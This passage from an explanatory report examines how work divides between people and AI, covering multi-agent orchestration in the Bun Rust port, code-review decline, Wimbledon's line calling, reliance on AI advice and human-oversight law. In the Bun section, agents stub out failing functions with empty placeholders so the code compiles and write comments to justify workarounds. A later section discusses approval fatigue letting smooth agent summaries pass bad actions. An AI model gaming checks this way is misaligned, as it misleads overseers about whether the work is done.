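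Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and entering the command. With more robots, the choice is harder and there are more situations to recall. Someone who uses the time she spends with one coding agent to estimate how many she could direct will therefore probably guess too high.

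A high fan-out isn't always desirable either. In another test, an average of 4.4 bouncing robots were moving when set to the slowest speed, and only 1.6 when set to five times that speed. But the fast robots covered nearly twice as much ground in total (1.6 × 5 = 8, compared with 4.4). Likewise, a slow coding agent leaves its user free for longer, which raises her fan-out without getting her more code.

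Designers still use the formula to choose team sizes. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, and each manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The experiment used fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

Averages like these hide busy moments, as Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut showed. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle test tubes would take up only 31% of a shared operator's time, but cautions that this figure does not limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task more difficult when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions, and their emotional arousal rose. Someone who can direct five agents for an hour may therefore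 be unable to do so all day.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a tool that developers use to run and test JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 AI agents at a time to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He did this because Bun had many bugs caused by mistakes in managing memory, and Rust's compiler rejects a large share of these mistakes before the program can run.

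In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did the rewrite with agents that ran on Claude models. He has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but he also describes in some detail what went wrong.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then prepared a second document about how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448.

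Agents worked in small groups. One wrote the translation, two or more looked for errors in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that a piece of code freed memory that another component was still using, even though the code had compiled without errors.

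The work was organised in about 50 "workflows", programs that start agents and pass work between them. At the peak, four ran at once with 16 agents each. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and asking Claude to change them when something went wrong.

#### How he got past the fan-out limit

If Sumner had directed all 64 agents separately, he would have needed a neglect time 63 times as long as the interaction time, according to the formula. If each interaction took five minutes, every agent would have had to work well by itself for over five hours. He avoided this by directing four workflows, because an instruction to a workflow reached all its agents. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the same advantage with robots: sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time for each.

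About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing the same files began running commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude add a rule to the workflow banning those commands, so he didn't have to find and correct each agent.

A bad instruction spreads just as widely. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, agents started replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this after a few hours. An orchestrator who directs agents in groups should therefore check early results closely, as Sumner did with his three trial files.

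#### How he decided to accept the result

The translation added just over a million lines. Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take about 280 hours, which is longer than the 11 days. Sumner read many parts himself and compared them with the original. For the rest, he checked that the reviewers were catching real differences and following the guides, and he relied on Bun's existing tests.

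Those tests make this job unusual. They were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked on both versions of Bun, and they made more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner merged the translation, making it the main version of the code, only after every test passed and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He still didn't consider it ready for a stable release.

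Sumner later reported 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. One came from code inside a debug-only check. Zig always ran that code, but Rust removed it from the version meant for users. The Zig and Rust code looked almost identical, and the debugging version worked. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19, though there may be others that nobody has found.

The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, not counting Sumner's own time or the later work, which included 11 rounds of security review. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, but nobody tested this, and he adds that Bun would never have spent a year that way.

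Outsiders can check some of the account. Sumner reported that Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number newer than any stable release in his own copy of Claude Code, which fits that claim. This finding doesn't show how reliable the Rust version is.

### A company that ran short of reviewers

Most software teams don't have a million checks to test whether a change is right, so colleagues have to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this code review changed at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the main code.

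The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when about 90% were labelled as AI-authored. Only part of this increase was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that the tools raised output by about 46%. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

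The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Converting these percentages into numbers shows where the extra work went, assuming that they start from the same months as the volume figure:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
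|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so some careful review continued, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

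We can't tell from this study whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security holes, crashes and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers who approve a change without comment aren't necessarily careless, since some changes have nothing wrong with them.

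He and colleagues measured how much each developer used AI, not how many agents each directed at once, so their figures aren't a direct test of fan-out. But the formula helps explain why people are tempted to check less, because checking results is part of interaction time. If the person in the earlier example cuts her five minutes per agent to two and a half by checking less, her fan-out rises from 5 to 9. Her output figures will improve immediately, while any errors she misses may take months to appear. A company that sets a target for merged changes should therefore also set one for how many of them a person reads, as He and colleagues recommend. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

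### When an AI is the orchestrator

An AI "lead agent", like the one in Claude's Research feature, can take over the same six steps. In the Bun port, Claude did some of this work by writing and editing the workflows that directed the other agents. For example, when the compiler produced about 16,000 errors, a workflow sorted them by the part of the program they affected and divided them among 64 agents.

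A lead agent can start checking a result as soon as a worker finishes, but if it misunderstands the goal, it can pass that misunderstanding to every worker. If the lead and the workers run on the same model, they may overlook the same mistakes. Starting reviewers fresh, without the writer's reasoning, as Sumner did, should make them less likely to accept the writer's weak justifications, but it can't give them knowledge that the model lacks.

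An AI orchestrator can also assign work to people. VizWiz, the early system for visually impaired users, already sent questions to online workers, but a fixed rule about confidence determined when. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, let the AI decide as it goes along. They give it a description of a person in the same form as the descriptions of software tools it can use. This description covers three things:

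- capabilities, such as creativity, judgement or being able to act in the physical world
- information, such as specialist knowledge, private facts and preferences
- authority, meaning which decisions need the person's approval and what the AI may share.

An AI orchestrator breaks a job into smaller tasks and decides which to do itself. When a task needs something listed in its description of a person, it asks her a specific question and uses the answer to continue. Unlike a software tool, she may refuse, want to negotiate, or take a long time to reply.

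Tang and colleagues argue for this design partly because of a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others. It found that combining people and AI tended to improve results when people alone were better at the task, and often worsened them when the AI alone was better. Tang and colleagues suspect the losses occur partly because people still have to coordinate the work even when the AI is better at it.

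#### The Human Tool experiment

Tang and colleagues tested the design with 32 people. Half planned a trip within a budget and other constraints, and half wrote a story outline. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one in which the AI led the work and called on the person, and one in which the person led and used the AI as a chatbot with the relevant tools. The order of the two versions varied between participants. Both versions used GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the models of 2026.

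| | Person leads | AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 73% | 87% |
| Story score from a language model | 59 | 68 |
| Share of comparisons won with human judges | 37% | 61% |
| Mental effort, story writing | 88 | 71 |

Mental effort also appeared to fall in travel planning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One participant complained of a "management burden" when leading the work herself. Others felt "carried along" when the AI led, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding points where people can reconsider the direction.

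It is hard to tell which part of the design helped. The AI-led version took over the planning, but it also asked more about people's preferences and was instructed to use encouragement, humour and emoji. Perhaps a chatbot that asked good questions while the person stayed in charge would have done just as well. Comparing the two would separate the benefit of AI leadership from that of better questions.

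The experiment also had only one AI and one person, who was working on her own trip or story. An employee who answers calls from ten AI agents would face the fan-out problem again, but she couldn't decide how many agents to take on or when they would interrupt her. She might also see only the small question she is asked. For example, if an agent asks a loan officer just to confirm an applicant's income, she may never learn that the loan was refused, and so can't object.

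### Who is primary when a person sets the goal and an AI assigns the work?

The Bun port is a good test because Sumner and Claude both contributed to nearly every step:

| Step | Sumner | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Split the goal | Chose to translate everything at once, as literally as possible | Wrote workflows that divided the files and errors |
| Choose workers | Required separate writers and reviewers | Filled all of these roles |
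| Set permissions | Called for a ban on risky commands | Added the ban to the workflow |
| Track progress | Read output and watched the test results | Sorted errors and failed tests into lists of work |
| Resolve conflicts | Had the workflow changed when agents disrupted each other | Corrected code after reviewers' objections |
| Accept results | Decided when to merge | Reviewed each change before it went in |

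Sumner could be considered primary because the project followed his judgement wherever he expressed it. He chose the language, the method and the standard for success. When agents filled the program with placeholders, he disagreed and they had to stop. He could have abandoned the translation at any time, and it couldn't become the main version until he merged it. By this reasoning, the agents were carrying out his plan.

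Claude can be called primary because the typical decision in this project was how to translate a particular piece of code and whether the translation was good enough. Claude made nearly all of these decisions, and there were far too many for one person to see. Sumner overruled the agents when he noticed a problem, but he hadn't judged the rest to be right just because he didn't object. Comparing Sumner to an architect and Claude to a builder also doesn't fit well if Claude drew most of the plans.

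Both answers are right, but about different decisions. Sumner was primary for whether to translate Bun and whether to merge the result, and Claude was primary for the individual translations. The definition used here goes by the ordinary case, so the translation work was a human-in-the-loop system. Sumner's ability to reject the result at the end doesn't change this, for the same reason that a clerk who signs everything isn't primary.

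This matters more when the goal leaves more open. Sumner's agents had to reproduce an existing program that had a very large set of tests, so most of their choices were about how to reach a result he had already specified. A broader goal leaves the AI to decide what the result should be. If a lender's manager asks an AI to make the loan department more profitable, the AI might have some agents raise interest rates, others refuse more self-employed applicants and others shorten the appeals process. The AI would have chosen all of these policies, even though the manager set the goal and could have cancelled the project at any time. An engineer who asks for a program that reads payslips and gets 50 known incomes right has decided much more than the manager, even if an AI assigns all the work in both cases.

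## What changes when the other party becomes primary?

Wimbledon has used both arrangements for the same task, judging whether a ball landed in or out. Through 2024, line judges made the calls, and a player who disagreed could ask for a ruling from Hawk-Eye, a system that tracks the ball with cameras. In 2025 the tournament replaced the line judges with the cameras, and the chair umpire now steps in if they fail. Because the task stayed the same, the change shows fairly clearly what depends on who makes the routine calls.

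### People call the lines and a machine reviews them

The men's professional tour began letting players challenge calls in March 2006. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024; first circulated as "AI Oversight and Human Mistakes") uses this change to study how umpires behave when a machine may correct them. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, so the researchers could count umpires' mistakes with and without review. They compared 109 men's singles matches without review to 589 with it. Like the tour, they treated Hawk-Eye's measurements as the truth. Its average error is 3.6 mm, compared with a tennis ball's width of 67 mm.

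Under review, umpires called "in" more often on the closest balls. When a ball landed out by less than 20 mm, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. When a ball landed in by less than 20 mm, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

This is probably because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. If the umpire wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, a successful challenge settles who won the point. If he wrongly calls it out, he stops the rally, and when Hawk-Eye overturns him he must decide whether to award the point or replay it, in front of a crowd and two players who may both object. An umpire who wants to avoid that argument will call doubtful balls in. Umpires also became less likely to repeat the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed in the same match, and this change was larger after a wrong "out".

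Overall, Almog and colleagues found no sign that umpires became careless because a machine might catch their mistakes. For balls that landed within 100 mm of the line, the umpires' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the hardest calls, serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%.

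The raw figures for balls within 100 mm of the line separate what the umpires did from what the challenges did:

| Errors per 100 close calls | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, before any challenge | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Players got only 28% of the mistakes corrected because they didn't challenge the rest. As a result, nine errors remained in every hundred close calls, even though decisions on appeal were almost never wrong.

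If the tour had predicted the benefit by applying the same correction rates to umpires' old mistakes, it would have expected 10.2 remaining errors, more than there actually were. But if a wrong "in" did ten times as much harm as a wrong "out", the actual weighted total would be about 46, compared with a predicted 44, because umpires had moved towards the more harmful mistake. A lender faces the same problem if it tests software for reviewing its officers' decisions only on old files. If an overturned refusal means an embarrassing call to the applicant and an overturned approval means only a note in the file, officers may start approving doubtful loans.

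The tour didn't introduce review at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. The changes within matches support their explanation. So do two 2026 studies they cite on baseball's challenge system, which found that umpires also adjust their calls in response to challenges.

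### The machine calls the lines and a person stands by

Wimbledon's new line-calling system uses more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, according to RNZ (2025). On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead over Sonay Kartal in the first set when Kartal hit a ball clearly past the baseline and the system made no call. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the set and the match.

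Somebody had switched the tracking off by mistake. A club spokesperson said it was off on part of one side of the court for a game (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). The club found that the system had missed three points before anyone noticed (KSL, *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*, 2025). Two other officials should have told Helwerth that it was down, but neither did. He had ruled on the previous two points himself and could have ruled on this one. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed he hadn't seen the ball properly, but Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he thought the ball was out.

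This backup was on court, free to act and qualified to make the call, but he had no warning that the system had failed. In tennis, no call means the ball was in, so a system that has stopped working is as silent as one that has tracked a good shot. Everyone can see when a line judge is absent, but an umpire who relies on cameras needs some other sign that they are working, such as a light that goes out when tracking stops.

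The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. That prevents a repeat of this mistake, but it also removes one way to stop the system if it begins to make false calls, though operators presumably have others. RNZ reported another error a few days later.

Bolton objected to press reports that described the system as AI. She said that it needed people to make sure it was functioning, and that the technology itself had worked "optimally". The cameras make the ordinary calls, so they are the primary party and this is a human-in-the-loop system, whether or not one calls it AI.

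### What the swap alters

| | Line judges call, Hawk-Eye reviews | Cameras call, the umpire is the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Default path | The judge's call stands unless a player challenges it | The cameras' call stands, and silence counts as "in" |
| Typical errors | Frequent misjudgements of balls near the line | Rare failures that can affect every ball until someone notices |
| Sources of bias | Eyesight, and a wish to avoid awkward reversals | How people set up the cameras, plus the umpire's own leanings when they fail |
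| Skills people need | Judging fast balls all day | Noticing a failure, then judging a ball with little recent practice |
| What to measure | First calls, corrected calls and the errors nobody challenged | The cameras' accuracy, the time they are down and how well the umpire copes |

Line judges' mistakes are mostly independent. A judge who misses one serve will probably get the next one right, and her colleague on the far line isn't affected. With electronic calling, one switch turned off the calls for part of a court. A tournament that swaps the roles therefore trades many small errors for a few that come in clusters, and a lower average error rate doesn't reflect this.

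Removing the line judges still left room for human bias, or at least the suspicion of it. Pavlyuchenkova thought that replaying the point favoured Kartal, who was playing in her home country. If the cameras had been working, nobody could have accused the umpire of favouritism over that ball. When they failed, he again had to use his discretion, on a point that mattered and without a measurement to support his decision.

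Natarajan and colleagues describe the same kinds of change in general terms. When the AI is primary, bias comes mainly from its training data and its human advisers. Some advisers may deliberately give it false information, so its designers need a way to judge each adviser's credibility. When a person is primary, the data can still be biased, and her interpretation of the AI's output adds a second source of bias. She may, for example, trust it only when it confirms what she already believed. She is also the one who has to judge credibility, which is why Natarajan and colleagues consider explanations so important in these systems.

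They would also evaluate the two kinds of system differently. For an AI that decides, the usual measures are accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real cases it finds). For an AI that supports a person, they recommend measuring the outcome the whole process is meant to improve, such as patients' health. They consider it useful for the first kind of system, and essential for the second, to run ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component and see what changes. A hospital could compare patients whose physicians get warnings with explanations, warnings alone, or no warnings. If patients in the last group do just as well, the hospital doesn't need the AI, even if its warnings are accurate.

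The Wimbledon failure suggests that a system with an AI in charge needs the wider evaluation too. The cameras would have scored excellent marks on an accuracy test that day, because the test would have left out the operator who turned them off, the officials who didn't report it and the umpire who replayed the point. Accuracy is a good measure of the AI, but it measures the whole system only if the AI is always running and people never intervene.

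### Early experiments: three principles

Tennis line judges don't see Hawk-Eye's result before they make a call, so tennis provides no evidence of how well people use a machine's advice. Most experiments on the use of such advice date from before 2025 and used simple risk scores or invented recommendations. They are outdated as evidence of what AI can do, but their findings about people may well have remained valid for longer.

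In their second paper, from 2019, Green and Chen proposed three principles for decisions that people make with an algorithm's help:

- Accuracy: people should make better predictions with the algorithm than without it.
- Reliability: people should be able to tell how accurate they and the algorithm are, and should rely on it more when it deserves it.
- Fairness: people should respond to the algorithm in the same way whatever the race or sex of the person they are judging.

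Online workers predicted how defendants would behave if released before trial and whether borrowers would repay their loans, in experiments that varied how they saw the algorithm's score. Only the accuracy principle held consistently. The workers couldn't judge how well they or the algorithm had done, didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better, and showed bias in how they used it.

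Unfairness is the least obvious of these failures, because it can happen even when the score is fair. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people followed the algorithm more readily when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. If a black defendant and a white defendant are both scored "high", and the judge accepts the first score but doubts the second, only the black defendant goes to jail. An audit of the algorithm alone would find nothing wrong.

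### Does it help to judge first?

In one version of Green and Chen's second experiment, people made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's and then revised theirs. This version gave the most accurate results, which suggests an easy way to reduce overreliance. Agudo and colleagues tested this approach with AI advice that was sometimes wrong.

In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave its own rating. It was right twice, and in the third case it contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first. These are the results for the case where the AI was wrong:

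| | AI's rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when giving their own judgement | 37% | 66% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |

The first row shows the harm done by seeing a wrong rating early. The second shows that having people judge first didn't undo that harm. People who had been right on their own changed their minds when the AI disagreed, and the remaining nine-point gap could be due to chance.

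Only 25 of the 150 ended up with the AI's wrong rating. Since there were three possible answers, the other 67 who got it wrong (45% of the total) must have chosen "medium". They had noticed that something didn't fit and compromised. Counting only how often people accepted the AI's answer would have missed most of the damage.

The second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, gave similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, while those who had already seen the AI's rating put it at 28. But when the wrong rating was on the screen, only about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right. Correct advice made no significant difference to people's own judgements this time, so the AI's mistakes had a larger effect than its correct advice.

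The participants were laypeople, and nobody told them how often the AI was wrong. Professionals who know a system's record might be more willing to keep to their own judgement. Even so, asking reviewers to record a first view, as the section on classifying systems recommended, works well as a measurement but only weakly as a safeguard. To strengthen the safeguard, Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI to flag possible mistakes, and sending disagreements to a third party. The German screening programme's safety net had the first two parts, but the radiologist settled disagreements with the AI herself.

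### What happens when people may adjust the answer

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, came close to testing this swap. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American high school students' percentile scores on a maths test. For each group of five student profiles, they chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two sets of estimates were almost identical. The estimate became the final answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

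People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its answer and 73% of the time when they could. But their changes slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, but they were slightly less likely to adjust the worst ones than the rest (60% against 64%), and when they did adjust the worst ones, they changed them by less. They had no way to spot a large error, because they saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used. When a student did far better than those facts suggested, the model's estimate still looked reasonable. A teacher who knew that the student had spent the summer studying maths might have corrected such an estimate. The experiment therefore shows what to expect from a reviewer who has no information beyond what the software uses.

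Sele and Chugunova see a trade-off, since people may accept an algorithm more readily if they can overrule it. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what people would use instead of the algorithm. Suppose adjustments always increase the error by 0.6 percentiles, and letting people adjust moves 7% of decisions from a worse source to the model. The gain outweighs the loss only if the other source is worse by more than 0.6/0.07, or about 8.6 percentiles, which is about half of the model's average error. An employer might well accept the loss if staff would otherwise ignore the software completely, but probably shouldn't if they already use it.

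### Why the better party matters

Vaccaro and others combined 106 such experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever party was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks that involved a decision, and the results were better when people and AI created something, such as a text. Vaccaro and others illustrate the pattern with two tasks from earlier work:

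| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. The difference depends on whether people can tell when to follow the AI.

Let *p* be the person's chance of being right alone and *a* the AI's. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in *p* × *a* of cases, and exactly one is right in

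*d* = *p* × (1 − *a*) + *a* × (1 − *p*)

Only the cases in *d* give the person a useful choice. If she picks the right answer in a share *q* of them, the two together are right in *p* × *a* + *q* × *d* of all cases. (This assumes that she never finds the right answer when both are wrong.)

For the hotel reviews, the person and the AI are both right in 40% of cases, and exactly one is right in 48%. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 60% of the cases where only one was right. Always following the AI would have been right in 69% of those cases. For the birds, exactly one is right in 36% of cases. People must have picked the right answer in about 86% of these, while always trusting themselves would have been right in 61%. These estimates assume that human and AI errors are independent, but the contrast between the two tasks is large enough to hold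 even if that assumption is somewhat wrong.

People often need the same skill to correct an AI as to do the task themselves. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused a crow with a raven, but people who barely beat a coin toss at spotting fake hotel reviews can't reliably tell when the AI has misjudged one. There are exceptions, such as a physician who remembers drug interactions less well than the AI but may still know that her patient is in acute pain, in which case her judgement adds something the AI couldn't have supplied.

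It follows that a better AI can turn a useful human override into a harmful one. Take a person who is right 80% of the time and picks the right answer in 75% of the cases where only one party has it:

| AI alone | Person and AI together | Compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 4.5 points better |
| 80% | 88% | 8 points better |
| 95% | 93.3% | 1.7 points worse |

The person is the same in each row. An organisation that tested its reviewers with an old model and then upgraded might keep them for a benefit that has disappeared. It would be unlikely to notice, because its results with the new model are the best it has ever had.

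The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, so the average of −0.23 shouldn't be read as a constant. More recent work points to the same mechanism. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Caplin and others, in which people relied on AI too much or too little because they misjudged accuracy, and another by Balakrishnan and others, in which people adjusted too little when the value of their own information changed. Both behaviors violate Green and Chen's reliability principle.

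### Recruiters with and without recommendations

A newer study with real professionals had a more encouraging result, though it measured fairness, not accuracy. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined about 59,000 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter first saw a list of AI-recommended candidates, which she could look through or skip, and could then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs herself. The database hid names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

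Kaya and Bogers could therefore compare three sets of candidates: those the AI recommended, those recruiters found after skipping the recommendations, and those recruiters chose after looking at the recommendations. They measured fairness as the ratio between the rates at which qualified women and qualified men are selected. If recruiters contact 20 of 100 qualified women and 25 of 100 qualified men, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

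Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first produced the fairest lists. The benefit extended to the candidates they later found in their own searches.

Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how hard they expected the job to be, so the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. If they used them more often in fields where men and women have similar CVs, the combination would look fairer than it is. Kaya also works at Jobindex. The company doesn't know whom the employers hired, so a fair list of contacts could still lead to unfair hiring.

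If the result holds up, the structure of the task may help explain it. Participants in the earlier experiments had to settle on one answer, so a person who disagreed with the AI had to choose between her own answer and the AI's. A recruiter builds a list, so she can combine her choices with the AI's by keeping its good suggestions, dropping the bad ones and adding people it missed. This resembles the creative tasks in which Vaccaro and others found better results. Kaya and Bogers also found that more deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer outcomes, so a company that used the recommendations mainly to make its recruiters faster could lose the benefit.

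### Swaps that nobody planned

Wimbledon announced its change in roles, dismissed its line judges and gave the umpire a new job. Elsewhere, the person and the system can switch roles without anyone deciding that they should. The person still has to approve everything, but she gradually stops judging what she approves. She keeps formal control while the system in effect makes the decisions, as happened with the loan officer who deferred to her software.

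Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents encourage approval fatigue. An agent repeatedly asks for permission to continue, and nearly all its requests are fine, so its user starts to approve them without reading closely. Reading closely is also hard, because the user has to keep track of the agent's plan, the tools it has used and what it has already changed. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is right because it passed its tests.

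Better AI can make this worse. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters with a high-quality AI did worse than inexperienced ones, apparently because they had stopped paying attention. The loss of practice described in the section on backups then makes it harder for a person to take back control, even if she notices she has lost it.

#### Approval as a training signal

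The most distinctive part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that when a tired user approves bad work, her approval can later be counted as evidence that the work was good, because developers often use people's reactions to judge or train their models.

Consider two invented versions of an agent, each of which proposes 100 actions. The first explains its plans in detail, and the second gives short, confident summaries that are easy to skim:

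| | Detailed plans | Smooth summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions proposed | 10 | 15 |
| Bad actions the user rejects | 8 | 3 |
| Approval rate | 92% | 97% |
| Bad actions that go ahead | 2 | 12 |

A developer who chooses by approval rate will pick the second version, which lets through six times as many bad actions. Training that rewards approval would push the model in the same direction. This can happen without anyone intending it, because approval is easier to count than careful judgement.

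Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility in a position paper that draws on other people's studies. They have good evidence for several of the links, such as people's preference for agreeable answers, but they don't show the whole loop in a deployed agent. A developer could also break the loop by independently checking a sample of approved actions and training on those results instead.

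#### Will people adapt?

One objection is that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent acts, often through many steps that the user must authorise along the way. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study how people use them. The first reply is stronger, because a user can reconsider before acting on a bad web page, but an agent may delete her files as soon as she approves a bad command. This shows only that adapting is harder, though, since a user who has lost files this way will presumably read the next deletion request before approving it.

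Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and better activity logs, which others expect to solve the problem, do help. But they point out that a tired user may not read them, and that a fluent explanation can persuade her to accept a mistake. In Agudo and colleagues' study, participants had all the evidence they needed and still moved towards the AI's wrong answer.

#### Taking control back, or giving it up on purpose

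An organisation can check its own records for signs of an unplanned swap. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, whether they take no longer over complicated requests than simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. As with the loan officer, none of these signs proves inattention, and whether reviewers catch planted errors is better evidence. The monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and if managers use it to rate employees, some will leave requests open longer to look attentive and then approve them unread.

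If the records show that the person no longer decides, one response is to restore her role. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and an end to targets that reward quick approval. They also advise against choosing an overseer who benefits when the AI's work is approved, which rules out the usual user of a coding agent.

The other response is to accept the swap for some decisions and design for it, as Wimbledon did. Suppose a programmer approves 300 commands a day and reads almost none of them. Her company could let the agent run the 290 that are easy to undo, check a sample of them later, and ask her only about the ten that could delete data or spend money. She would have formal control over far fewer commands, but she would have time to read all ten.

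## What does the law ask of the human, and who answers for errors?

The programmer's company was free to let its agent run 290 commands a day without approval. Organisations that make decisions about people often have less freedom, because several laws require a person to take part. None of these laws depends on who the primary party is. Most require that a person can approve decisions before they take effect, stop the system, or review decisions on appeal, and a role designed to satisfy one law may not satisfy another.

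| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A gate, or usually an appeal where an exception applies | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | High-risk AI, such as credit scoring and hiring software | A switch | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
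| Digital Services Act, Article 20 (EU) | Complaints about content moderation | An appeal that involves people | Applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Much the same decisions as the EU's Article 22 | Usually an appeal | Applies since February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Decisions about loans, housing, education, work and health care | An opt-out or an appeal, unless a person is properly involved | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
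| California's SB 947 | Firing and disciplining workers | A gate | Signed, not yet in effect |

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Baum and Laux think the natural reading of Article 22 is that it calls for a gate, since a person has to be part of the decision.

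Three exceptions weaken this considerably. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa* lists them: the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human then reviews decisions on appeal instead of before they take effect. The invented lender, whose software refuses 300 applicants a month without an officer seeing them, would need one of these exceptions.

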